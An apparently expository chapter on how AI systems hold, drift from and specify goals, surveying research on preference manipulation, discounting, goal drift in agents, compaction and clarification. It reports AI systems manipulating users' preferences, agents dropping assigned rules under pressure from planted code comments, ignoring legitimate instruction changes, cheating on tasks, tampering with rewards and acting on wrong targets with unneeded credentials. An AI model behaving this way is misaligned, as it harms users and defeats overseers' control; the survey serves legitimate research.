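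Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the site when an algorithm ranked tweets for engagement. Their behaviour therefore favoured the algorithm, but they said they would rather not see the political tweets it chose.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the roughly 20 tweets in each person's pool by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The resulting top ten were less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because the new ranking removed tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Serving people's stated preferences could therefore narrow what they read, though a platform would have far more than 20 tweets to choose from. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility greatly reduced it without showing people more from their own side.

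The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured only one moment. It still shows that clicks can be a poor guide to what people want on reflection. Survey answers may not reveal people's lasting wants either, since people also answer surveys in a particular mood and may prefer to sound high-minded.

### When the machine can change what a person wants

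Alice has both wants at once at eleven o'clock, but preferences can also replace one another, and a machine can influence which ones come next. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might learn to soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging her to eat well. She would end up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might be horrified by the change.

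In the original assistance game, the human's preferences θ never change. Carroll and colleagues let the machine's actions change them. Their model gives the probability of the next state and the next θ together,

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s is the present state and a is the machine's action. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same action can be good by Alice's old preferences and bad by her new ones. Sometimes no policy is best by every θ that she could come to have. The designer then has to decide whose judgement counts, Alice's now or Alice's later.

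Their simplest example is Bob, whose recommendation system can show him conspiracy theories. The first showing is worth −100 by his original preferences. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further showing is worth +100 by his new preferences. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0, and the system scores each step by the preferences he has at that step. The total is −100 after one showing, 0 after two and +100 after three. If the system plans at least three steps ahead, it will convert him.

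Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him, but this rule can also fail. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. By his original preferences, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would score every day of that life at −10. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules.

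| Whose judgement the machine goes by | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It gains by making them easier to please |
| The person at the end | It can manipulate them freely if they approve afterwards |
| The person at the start | It holds them to preferences they might have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the machine | It can't help them improve on that, and may still influence them |
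| The person at each moment, but without changing how their preferences develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, ignoring all later steps | It can still manipulate them in a single step |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer may choose badly |
| Every set of preferences they could have, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction passes |

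No formula is likely to solve this, because the scores don't include how a preference changed. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that Bob dreads until he can play, the same scores describe a good teacher. The difference seems to be whether Bob understood what was happening and could have refused. The strict last rule suits a recommendation system, because few people ask one to change their values, but it would be a bad rule for a tutor or a therapist, whose clients come because they want to change.

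Carroll and colleagues point out that people help each other acceptably without a complete theory. When Alice first makes the rule about food, the assistant could ask her what it should do if she changes her mind. It would then have her own instruction about whether to follow her earlier or later wishes, though she might come to reject that instruction too.

Making the machine plan less far ahead helps only in some cases. A system that plans two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob. But a system that plans only one step ahead will show people clickbait, because they click immediately and lose trust in it only later. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid this.

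### How discounting sets a machine's reach

Designers of reinforcement learning agents usually set how far ahead an agent looks with the discount factor γ, as in the assistance game. Suppose an agent can take 15 points now or work towards 100 points that it will receive in 200 steps. With γ = 0.99, the distant reward is worth

100 × 0.99^200 ≈ 13

so the agent takes the 15. With γ = 0.995, the distant reward is worth about 37, so the agent works towards it. The choice flips at a γ of roughly 0.9906. For an agent with γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 is worth waiting for if it is up to 188 steps away. For one with γ = 0.995, the limit is 378 steps.

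Even the first agent gives the distant reward some weight, since it would pursue the 100 points if the 15 were not available. In this sense it has a short-term and a long-term goal at once, but both count toward a single total, and the agent pursues whichever adds more to it.

Discounting of this kind is consistent over time. If the agent with γ = 0.99 considers the same choice 200 steps in advance, the 15 points are worth 2.0 and the 100 points 1.8, so it still prefers the 15. People, however, often change their minds as a reward gets closer. Psychologists describe this with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward r that is t steps away is worth r/(1 + kt). With k = 0.05, 200 steps before the choice, the 100 points are worth 4.8 and the 15 points 1.4. When the 15 points are available at once, the 100 are worth only 9. Alice's change of mind about her alarm fits this pattern. A machine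 that learned her preferences assuming that she discounts consistently would misread either her evening choice or her morning one.

Discounting affects Bob too. If the system plans indefinitely, converting him is worth

−100 + 100γ + 100γ² + … = −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ)

This is positive whenever γ is above 1/2. A machine can therefore be far too short-sighted to wait for the 100 points and still have a reason to manipulate him.

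### Slow levels and fast levels

The discount factor applies to each step, so a machine that acts often plans only a short time ahead. A robot that moves its motors ten times a second takes 200 steps in 20 seconds. If it planned Alice's breakfast one movement at a time, it would also have to choose among an enormous number of possible sequences.

*Hierarchical reinforcement learning* deals with this by letting a machine choose whole courses of action. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave the standard definition of such a course, an *option*, in 1999. It has three parts:

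- the states in which it may start
- a policy, which picks each action while the option runs
- the probability of stopping in each state.

The option "go to the kitchen" might start anywhere in the house, steer the robot through the rooms, and stop when it reaches the kitchen or finds the door locked. If the option takes k steps and ends in state s′, its value is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1)r_(k−1) + γ^k V(s′)

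where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards on the way and V(s′) is the value of being in s′. If each option takes 20 steps, the robot makes only 10 choices in 200 steps, which makes planning much easier. But it doesn't make the robot more patient. Because γ still counts every step, 100 points at the end are still worth only 13 with γ = 0.99. If the designer lets the level that chooses options discount once per choice instead, the same reward is worth about 90.

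In some designs, the slow level sets a subgoal, such as "be at the kitchen door", instead of choosing from a list of ready-made options. The fast level earns reward for getting closer to that subgoal, and only the slow level earns reward for Alice's breakfast. One machine then works towards goals on two time scales, and the fast level's goal is instrumental to the slow level's.

The arrangement can fail when the two goals diverge. If the fast level earns reward only for getting closer to the door, it may knock over a vase on the way. If Alice leaves for work, the robot may carry on to the kitchen even though nobody wants breakfast any more. The slow level can prevent this by checking at every step whether another option has become more valuable. Sutton and colleagues proved that switching whenever one has never lowers the expected reward if the robot's estimates are correct. Their proof doesn't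 account for the time that checking takes.

### Plans as commitments

Michael Bratman gave limited time for thinking a central role in his theory of intention, published in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argued that intentions are more than strong desires because they settle what to do. Ana can rationally want both to visit her mother on Saturday and to work an extra shift that day, but once she intends to visit her mother, she can't rationally also intend to work the shift.

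Her plan is partial, since she hasn't decided how to get there. It gives her a problem to solve, whether to take the train or the bus, and limits the solutions she has to consider. She can ignore any journey that arrives on Sunday, and she needn't compare the visit with everything else she could do on Saturday.

Intentions also resist reconsideration. If Ana wakes up on Saturday and would rather stay in bed, she doesn't have to start deliberating again, though she should if she hears that her mother is ill with something infectious. A long-term goal can therefore survive a passing desire without having to outweigh it at every moment.

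Computer scientists built this idea into *belief-desire-intention* programs. The program repeats a cycle:

1. It updates its beliefs about the world.
2. It lists courses of action that would satisfy its desires.
3. It discards those that conflict with its existing intentions, unless one is important enough to justify reconsidering.
4. It commits to one of the rest, and fills in more detail when it needs to.
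5. It carries out the next step, and drops any intention that it has achieved or that has become impossible.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished three degrees of commitment to an intention. A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also gives up if it believes success is impossible. An *open-minded* agent also gives up if it no longer has the goal that the intention served. A household robot should be open-minded, or it will make breakfast even after Alice has cancelled her request.

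How often the program should reconsider its plans depends on how fast its surroundings change. In simulations, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) found that when the world changed slowly, agents that finished each plan before reconsidering did better than agents that reconsidered at every step, but they did worse when the world changed fast.

These programs show that a machine can literally hold goals on different time scales. The program keeps a record of the long-term intention in memory and checks it before making each new commitment. In most versions, however, programmers must write the possible plans by hand.

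### Do language-model agents keep to their goals?

An agent built on a language model can make its own plans, but nothing forces it to consult them. It usually gets its goal from a *system prompt*, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Everything the agent reads and writes is added after those instructions. *Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal as this later text accumulates.

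*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured how far AI agents drifted from an assigned goal in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails then pushed it towards the other goal. The drift score is the fall in the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2. After 30 rounds with a plain prompt, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A prompt that told them to pursue only their assigned goal reduced drift sharply.

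In a second test, Arike and colleagues gave the agent goals on two time scales. It had to make profits first, as a means to cutting emissions later, and notice when it was time to switch. They wanted to know whether the agent would keep pursuing profit after that point. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the emissions goal after only 16 rounds of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invested correctly even after 64 rounds, though it sometimes failed to sell all the polluting stocks it still held. The other models were also worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

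Distance from the original instruction didn't explain much of the drift. When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking rounds with one long stretch of meaningless text, most models drifted far less. The researchers suspect that agents imitate their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

Newer models have done better on the first test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then had other models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its mistakes, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version with a planned switch of goals, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten rounds. Most of the others put new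 money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones. Inherited drift matters because agents increasingly continue work that other agents began.

Some of this apparent drift may be misunderstanding, since GPT-5 mini did much better when the prompt made clear that the budget included stocks the agent already held. Keeping to a goal can also be a mistake. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions halfway through, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. An assistant that did this would be ignoring a legitimate change of instructions.

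An agent may also depart from its prompt because of more lasting values it learned in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another. In one experiment, the rule favoured speed over security, while comments in the code argued for security. GPT-5 mini kept the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed, it showed little drift. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, broke a rule requiring it to anonymise users' data when comments claimed that anonymising made the product less accurate.

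GPT-5 mini may not have been at fault, since some comments appeared to come from auditors or a security team, and a human programmer might also have concluded that the policy had changed. But anyone who can edit the code can write such a comment, so an agent that trusts it lets a stranger decide which of its goals takes priority.

### What a summary leaves out

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*. When a long task fills the window, the software around the model usually has it write a summary and continue from that, a process called *compaction*. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines what the summaries lose.

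In one test, an agent had to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The prompt set three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The omissions increased because each summary built on the one before. The instructions for writing the summaries asked for constraints that should persist, but summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex still omitted 2.73 rules on average, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

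The agents mostly kept working towards the goal. Compacting earlier made no clear difference to the scores of the two models with the largest context windows that compacted often enough to test. An agent can reread its unfinished program and see what it is trying to build, but it can't find the rule against using the internet in any file. Some agents did cheat, but they began before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't be why they started.

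Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the users' requirements about what to build, 36% of their instructions about how to work, and 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. Language models counted the losses, and a different judge gave a somewhat higher overall loss, but the gap between the kinds of instruction is large. Alice's agent might remember to book a holiday but forget that she asked it to check before paying.

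Long runs also fail for reasons other than memory. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, reports that every model tested on Vending-Bench, which simulates running a vending-machine business, sometimes fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to the context window filling up.

### A long task is not a lasting goal

The best-known measure of how well AI agents handle long tasks is METR's *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that an agent is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the best models' horizon was about 110 minutes and had doubled roughly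 every seven months since 2019.

An agent with a time horizon of ten hours may therefore work towards a goal for only a few minutes, on a task that would take an expert all day. The tasks also don't usually test whether the agent would keep its goal if somebody tempted it with another. A thermostat keeps the same goal for years, but its time horizon would be almost zero. The agents that lost their rules in compaction could still complete many tasks, so a score based on completed tasks would have missed the loss.

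The measure has limits even for task length. METR (2026) uses only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and its estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Horizons also vary by kind of work. METR (2026) reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

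Agents' ability to complete longer tasks is some evidence that they can remember a goal when nothing competes with it, because an agent that forgot what it was doing would fail most long tasks.

### Does a goal in a file count as held?

Many agents keep their long-term goals in a prompt or a plan file. This may still count as holding the goals, rather than merely reading them, since people rely on notes too. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in a notebook that he always carries and trusts. They argued that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people.

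The same reasoning suggests that where a goal is stored matters less than how it affects the agent's actions. Agents act on their goals, so a line in a file that never affects what an agent does isn't one of its goals. If Ana writes "learn Greek" in her diary and never opens a textbook, she has at most a wish. An agent that rereads "finish Alice's thesis by June" before each day's work, and plans the day around it, has a better claim to hold that goal than an agent that has the whole thesis plan in its context window but ignores it.

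We can test whether an agent holds both kinds of goal by changing the long-term goal and seeing whether its short-term work changes. Suppose the agent is tidying references today for a deadline in June. If Alice moves the deadline to next week, it should leave the references and turn to the missing chapter. If it carries on, only the short-term goal was guiding it. An agent that passes holds both goals at once, but anybody who can edit the file that stores its goals can replace them. This is useful if the editor is Alice and dangerous otherwise.

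### Linking requests to wider goals

A plan file usually covers a single task. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) propose a lasting record of a person's work goals that every AI system helping them could consult. If Alice asks for a summary of a report, the best one depends on whether she is preparing for a meeting or drafting a proposal, which her request may not mention.

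The record would be a network of goals. Each entry would cover up to seven questions about a goal: what, who, who else, when, where, why and how. "Why" links a goal to the broader goals it serves, and "how" links it to the steps towards it. Several routes can lead to one goal, and a step towards one goal can hinder another. If Alice asks for help with a third side project, an assistant with this record could point out that her thesis is due in June.

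Molinaro and colleagues want the record to distinguish goals Alice has endorsed from those a machine has only inferred. People often leave out objectives they later recognise as important, so a machine's suggestions could help. But Molinaro and colleagues cite a study in which people were less likely to act on goals an AI had written for them than on goals they had written themselves, even though the AI's were better formulated. The machine should therefore offer its guesses for Alice to accept or correct. She would also have to update the record as her goals change, and constant requests to confirm it could become a burden.

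They present a proposal without experiments and acknowledge that representing a goal is different from acting on it. An agent with an excellent map of Alice's goals could still lose its rules in a summary or follow a stranger's comment. The map also wouldn't determine whether her request tonight should override what she endorsed last month, though it would let the assistant notice the conflict and ask her.

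It would also give other people a detailed view of her. An employer could use it to monitor her goals or to tell her what they should be. Molinaro and colleagues therefore want limits on who can see each goal, including limits on managers and other AI systems.

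## Can a machine pursue a goal that is only vaguely stated?

An assistant can keep track of all Alice's goals and still not know what some of them require. Suppose she asks it to keep her flat comfortable this winter. She may never have compared a warm, stuffy flat with a cool, airy one, so she ranks neither above the other. Or she may have exactly 21 degrees in mind, but the assistant can't tell whether she means 21 or 18. Or they may both know that she wants 21 degrees, but she doesn't mind if the flat is half a degree off.

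These kinds of imprecision call for different responses. If Alice has an exact temperature in mind, the assistant can ask her what it is. If she hasn't made up her mind, asking only prompts her to decide, and if she isn't fussy, asking wastes her time.

Two outcomes can be unranked without being equally good. If Alice thought the two flats equally good, saving £1 on the airy one would settle her choice. If she still can't choose, she hasn't ranked them. A single utility function can't represent this because it gives each flat a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A set of functions can represent it. Suppose one function favours warmth and another favours fresh air, and one flat ranks above another only if both functions give it the higher number. A warm, airy flat then ranks above a cold, stuffy one, but the warm, stuffy flat and the cool, airy one remain unranked.

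### Making a vague goal more definite

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means, not ends. Aurel Kolnai argued in 1962 that they deliberate about ends too. David Wiggins added in 1975 that much practical reasoning is working out what would count as achieving an end. If Alice wants a good holiday, she has to decide what would count as one before a train timetable can help her.

Henry Richardson developed this idea into a theory of specification in 1994. Roughly, a definite goal specifies a vague one if it adds details such as when, where or how, and achieving it also achieves the vague goal. For example, "keep the flat at 21 degrees and air it every morning" could specify "keep the flat comfortable". "Keep the heating bill down" fails the second condition, because leaving the flat freezing would also keep the bill down.

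Even goals that look exact may need to be specified further. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, considers a machine that has to make as many paperclips as possible. It isn't clear whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could use because the machine has turned all the paper into more clips. If only usable clips counted, the machine would be much less dangerous. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine has to answer many of them itself.

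Petersen raises a difficulty he calls Hume's dilemma. If a machine has a reason to revise its final goal, it must have judged that goal by some further standard, and that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Instrumental goals don't raise this problem. For example, the chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen because keeping it usually helps it win, but it will sacrifice the queen when that wins the game.

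People seem to learn final goals. In Dickens's story, Ebenezer Scrooge gives up hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer. He may always have wanted to be happy and merely found a better means, but "happiness" is so vague that finding a means to it is hard to distinguish from working out what it is.

Petersen's answer is that an agent can specify a vague goal by looking for overall *coherence* among its beliefs and goals. Some of them support each other and others conflict, and the agent may revise any of them to make the whole fit together better. He compares this to seating guests at a wedding. Suppose Ana, Ben, Carol and Dan have to sit at two tables for two, and each possible pair has a score for how well they get on:

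- Ana and Ben 3, Carol and Dan −4: total −1
- Ana and Carol 1, Ben and Dan 1: total 2
- Ana and Dan 0, Ben and Carol 1: total 1.

The best seating plan separates Ana and Ben, even though they get on better than any other pair. Seating problems quickly become too large to solve exactly as the number of guests grows. Forty guests can sit at five tables of eight in more than 10^22 ways.

Whether coherence escapes the dilemma depends on whether it is itself a goal. Petersen described it in 2016 as a standard with enough substance to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) allows that one could call it the agent's true final goal, which the agent can never learn or revise. This concedes much of the dilemma but does little harm to the theory, because the vague goal still limits which ways of keeping the flat comfortable an assistant may consider.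 Coherence helps the assistant choose among them, but on its own gives it no reason to heat anything.

A more serious problem is that a machine can become coherent in the wrong way. Suppose the flat is at 17 degrees and Alice wants it comfortable. The assistant could remove the conflict by turning up the heating, by concluding that the thermometer is wrong, or by deciding that 17 degrees is comfortable. Petersen calls the last of these "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. People do it when they decide they never wanted something they can't have.

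Coherence alone does not favour turning up the heating. To ensure that the assistant does so, a designer has to make thermometer readings and Alice's complaints very hard to override. The method's safety therefore depends on how the designer weights the evidence. Elijah Millgram, who has defended specification, adds that "coherence" is itself vague and needs specifying.

### Averaging over possible goals

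If Alice knows what she wants and the assistant doesn't, it can treat her goal as an unknown fact. Petersen describes a design by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, adapted from Daniel Dewey, in which a machine considers many possible utility functions and gives each a probability of being the right one. It scores a world w by the average

Û(w) = P(U₁ is right | w) × U₁(w) + P(U₂ is right | w) × U₂(w) + …

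Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to "comfortable" meaning warm and 0.4 to it meaning quiet. It can run a noisy fan heater, put a silent radiator on low, or leave everything off.

| Option | If she means warm | If she means quiet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan heater | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Radiator on low | 6 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Everything off | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |

The machine chooses the radiator, although this is not the best option under either interpretation. It would choose the fan heater only if the probability of "warm" were above 2/3.

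The scores for "warm" and "quiet" have to be in the same units, as Alice's and Bob's utilities did when a robot added them. The method also assumes that Alice has decided what she means by "comfortable". If she hasn't, the probabilities don't describe anything, but the average still produces a complete ranking.

Something must determine which function is the right one. In Bostrom's example, it is whatever values he has described in a sealed envelope. A machine with this goal would have little reason to harm people while it investigated, since those values probably forbid it. Bostrom accepts that the machine's final goal never changes and that the machine only learns more about what the goal requires. He therefore accepts, as Hume's dilemma suggests, that a fixed standard lies behind the learning, and he makes use of that standard.

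The machine can also influence the evidence about what Alice wants. The radiator now scores 6.8, but if the assistant talked Alice into saying that she cares only about quiet, leaving everything off would score close to 10. This gives the assistant an incentive to persuade her. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter found the same kind of incentive in a related design that learns its utility function from rewards. They proposed a remedy but doubted that it would work in general.

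### How closely to hit a target

Active inference, a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, quantifies an agent's tolerance for error. The agent represents a goal as a prediction about what it will sense, and acts to make the prediction come true. Each prediction has a *precision*, which is 1 divided by its variance. A target of 21 degrees with a precision of 4 has a variance of 0.25, so its standard deviation is half a degree. With a precision of 1, the standard deviation is one degree.

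Suppose Alice's heating has a target of 21 degrees with precision 4, for comfort, and another of 18 degrees with precision 1, to save energy. It settles at the temperature x that makes 4(x − 21)² + (x − 18)² as small as possible:

x = (4 × 21 + 1 × 18) / (4 + 1) = 20.4

This is a sensible compromise if both targets matter to Alice, but it can be a poor choice if she has only one and the machine is unsure which. Suppose her target is 21 with probability 0.8 and 18 with probability 0.2, and she objects to any error of more than half a degree. A setting of 20.4 is then certain to be wrong, whereas 21 has an 80% chance of being right.

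As in hierarchical reinforcement learning, a slow upper level can set targets for a fast lower level. Here it can also set the precision of each target. Once an hour, the upper level might check the forecast, the electricity price and whether Alice is home, then set 18 degrees with low precision while she is out. The lower level adjusts the radiators every few seconds. If an open window keeps the flat at 14 degrees, the lower level reports the error, and the upper level can change the target or tell Alice about the window.

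Engineers have long used this pattern, called cascade control, in industrial controllers. Researchers have also used active inference to make robot arms reach for objects. Machines can therefore pursue strict and loose targets at different speeds, but in these systems people have already chosen what to measure. Precision determines how closely the heating keeps to 21 degrees, but not whether 21 degrees is comfortable. Petersen observes that Friston's approach takes the specification of goals for granted.

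### When one agent's goals conflict

Specifying a goal often reveals several competing goals. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. According to a well-known story, the philosopher Ernest Nagel suggested that he apply his own theories, and Raiffa replied, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious." Raiffa later said that he and his wife did score and weigh ten objectives.

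Petersen illustrates the problem with three objectives and scores of his own:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harvard** | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| **Columbia** | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Neither university is better on everything, so the choice depends on the rule for combining the scores.

| Rule | Harvard | Columbia | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 19 | 20 | Columbia |
| Weights of 5, 3 and 2 | 67 | 61 | Harvard |
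| Weights of 3, 3 and 4 | 61 | 69 | Columbia |
| Research first, the rest only to break ties | 7 | 5 | Harvard |
| At least 5 on every objective | Fails on culture | Passes | Columbia |

Weighting lets a large enough gain on one objective make up for any loss on another, which strict priority never allows. If research comes first, Harvard wins even if Columbia scores 100 on everything else. Strict priority suits a rule such as "don't injure anyone", but it is too rigid for most goals, because exact ties are rare and so the lower objectives would hardly ever count.

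Minimum thresholds let a lower-priority objective count once the higher-priority ones are good enough. But they may rule out every option, as a minimum of 6 on all three objectives would here. They may also leave several options, and then another rule is needed to choose between them.

Thresholds can also select compromises that no weighting would. Suppose one flat scores 10 for quiet and 0 for light, another scores 0 for quiet and 10 for light, and a third scores 4 for both. If the weights add up to 1, one of the first two flats always totals at least 5, so the third, which totals 4, can't win. But if each score must be at least 3, only the third flat qualifies. An assistant looking for a flat for Alice could first apply the minimums she won't give up, then weigh whatever else she cares about.

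None of these rules explains where the weights or minimums come from. Petersen argues that people agonise over such choices because some combinations really are better for them and they don't know which. He takes this as a sign that the separate objectives serve a further, vaguer goal, such as happiness. But people might also agonise because they haven't ranked the options and have to form a preference.

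The Raiffas then behaved for a week as if they had accepted the result, to see how well they slept. They may have been discovering what they already wanted, or getting used to one option until they wanted it.

### Blending many simple goals

Petersen proposes to give a machine a complex goal by combining many simple ones. If a designer wants a machine to make people happy and rewards it only for seeing smiles, the machine might cover the world with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Petersen would also reward it for laughter, contented sighs, people's own reports of happiness, certain brain scans and an absence of coercion. Other rules would limit how far the machine could trade one reward for another, for example by penalizing it steeply if any reward stayed too low for too long. To balance these rewards, the machine might have to look for something that explains the signals, and might arrive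 at the idea of happiness.

His argument relies on an analogy with perception. A frog that snaps at any small dark moving spot will also snap at a metal ball, so it is unclear whether its brain represents a fly or just a spot. If the frog also had to sense warmth and a smell before snapping, fewer interpretations would fit its behaviour. Similarly, a machine that earns reward only for the sight of paperclips can tape a photograph of paperclips over its camera. If it must also feel wire passing through it and hear clips landing on a pile, cheating becomes harder.

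Petersen thinks evolution used this method on humans. Rewards for eating, sex and caring for children together led enough people to reproduce. But it's a worrying precedent, because people have found ways to enjoy the rewards without reproducing.

He calls his own main objection the recipe problem. Nobody knows which simple goals to combine, or in what proportions, to produce the intended complex goal. Cooks find a recipe by trial and error, but after a first failure with a machine far more intelligent than people, there may be no chance to try again. The objection is weaker for a household assistant, since Alice can complain and the developer can adjust the mixture of goals.

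Extra signals also protect only against tricks that leave some of the signals unaffected. In a note to his 2016 paper, Petersen accepts that they would help less against a machine that can redesign itself, since it could tamper with the rewards internally. Even a machine that did not tamper with its rewards could settle on the wrong explanation of the signals. For example, a drug that people took willingly might produce smiles, laughter and reports of happiness without giving them a life they would have chosen on reflection.

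### Do language models ask or guess?

AI assistants get vague requests every day, but in ordinary conversation they seldom ask what the user means. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) reports that in chat logs from older models, the models asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, while their users did so in 6%. In a separate dataset, people playing the assistant also did so in 2% of turns, though the tasks were different. But the models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

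*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but don't point out the ambiguity when simply asked to answer it. The low rate therefore doesn't show that they fail to detect ambiguity. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

A model's guesses about what a user wants matter more when it can act on them. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks for AI agents and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. One set had 100 tasks, chosen partly because Claude Opus 4.5 could do them with full instructions. With information missing, the model succeeded on 47% of these tasks without the tool and 78% with it. A task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

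Agents also asked fewer questions when the user seemed busy. Over 300 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its prompt described a user waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive. It also made less progress on its tasks with the executive prompt. This suggests that developers can change how often models ask questions without teaching them anything new about ambiguity.

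Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how AI agents handle vague and missing information in *AM-Bench*. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools. Each of the 48 tasks had one complete version and six incomplete ones. An agent succeeded if it finished the task and obeyed its constraints. Agents succeeded 76.5% of the time on the complete versions.

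| What was unclear | Agent asked | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% |

Agents can still act on a vague goal, and they asked about ambiguous goals less than half as often as about missing ones. Pu and colleagues similarly noticed that a phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident mistake, whereas leaving the phrase out may have helped them see that something was missing.

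The zero in the last row is partly due to the scoring, because Huang and colleagues judged agents by rules the agents hadn't been told. But in some tasks the agents read secret credentials they didn't need, and a careful person might have checked first. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. Huang and colleagues estimate that answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about constraints.

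Wrong guesses can do damage. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of model and harness on 69 kinds of software maintenance task, such as deleting old files or restarting a service, with each task worded in 32 ways. Among the runs in which an agent acted, 67.9% were safe and correct when the request named its target exactly. When the request was vaguest about the target, only 8.6% were safe and correct, and in 75.1% the agent acted on a wrong target.

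Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread to shared systems (64.0% of runs) as when it couldn't (65.5%). They asked for clarification more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently more often as the intended action became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent can easily ask which of three branches to delete, but has nothing definite to ask about when the intention is vague. If so, agents may be least likely to ask about the kind of goal that most needs to be clarified.

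The share of runs in which agents asked questions varied from 1.7% to 44.5%. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in one harness as in another, so the rate depends on the harness as well as the model. Several of the tested models were small, and all ran without the confirmation steps that many users leave on.

An agent also has to ask early enough. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, supplied missing information at different points in a task. On one benchmark, clarifying the goal a tenth of the way through raised the success rate from 0.40 to 0.78, close to the 0.80 achieved with full instructions. Clarifying it halfway through raised the rate only to 0.44. Information about which data to use lost its value more gradually, perhaps because agents can discover some of it by exploring.

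When agents could choose whether and when to ask for clarification, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 and Claude asked their first question about halfway through a session, too late to help much with an unclear goal. All three models had asked more often in Pu and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, so the rates depend heavily on the set-up.

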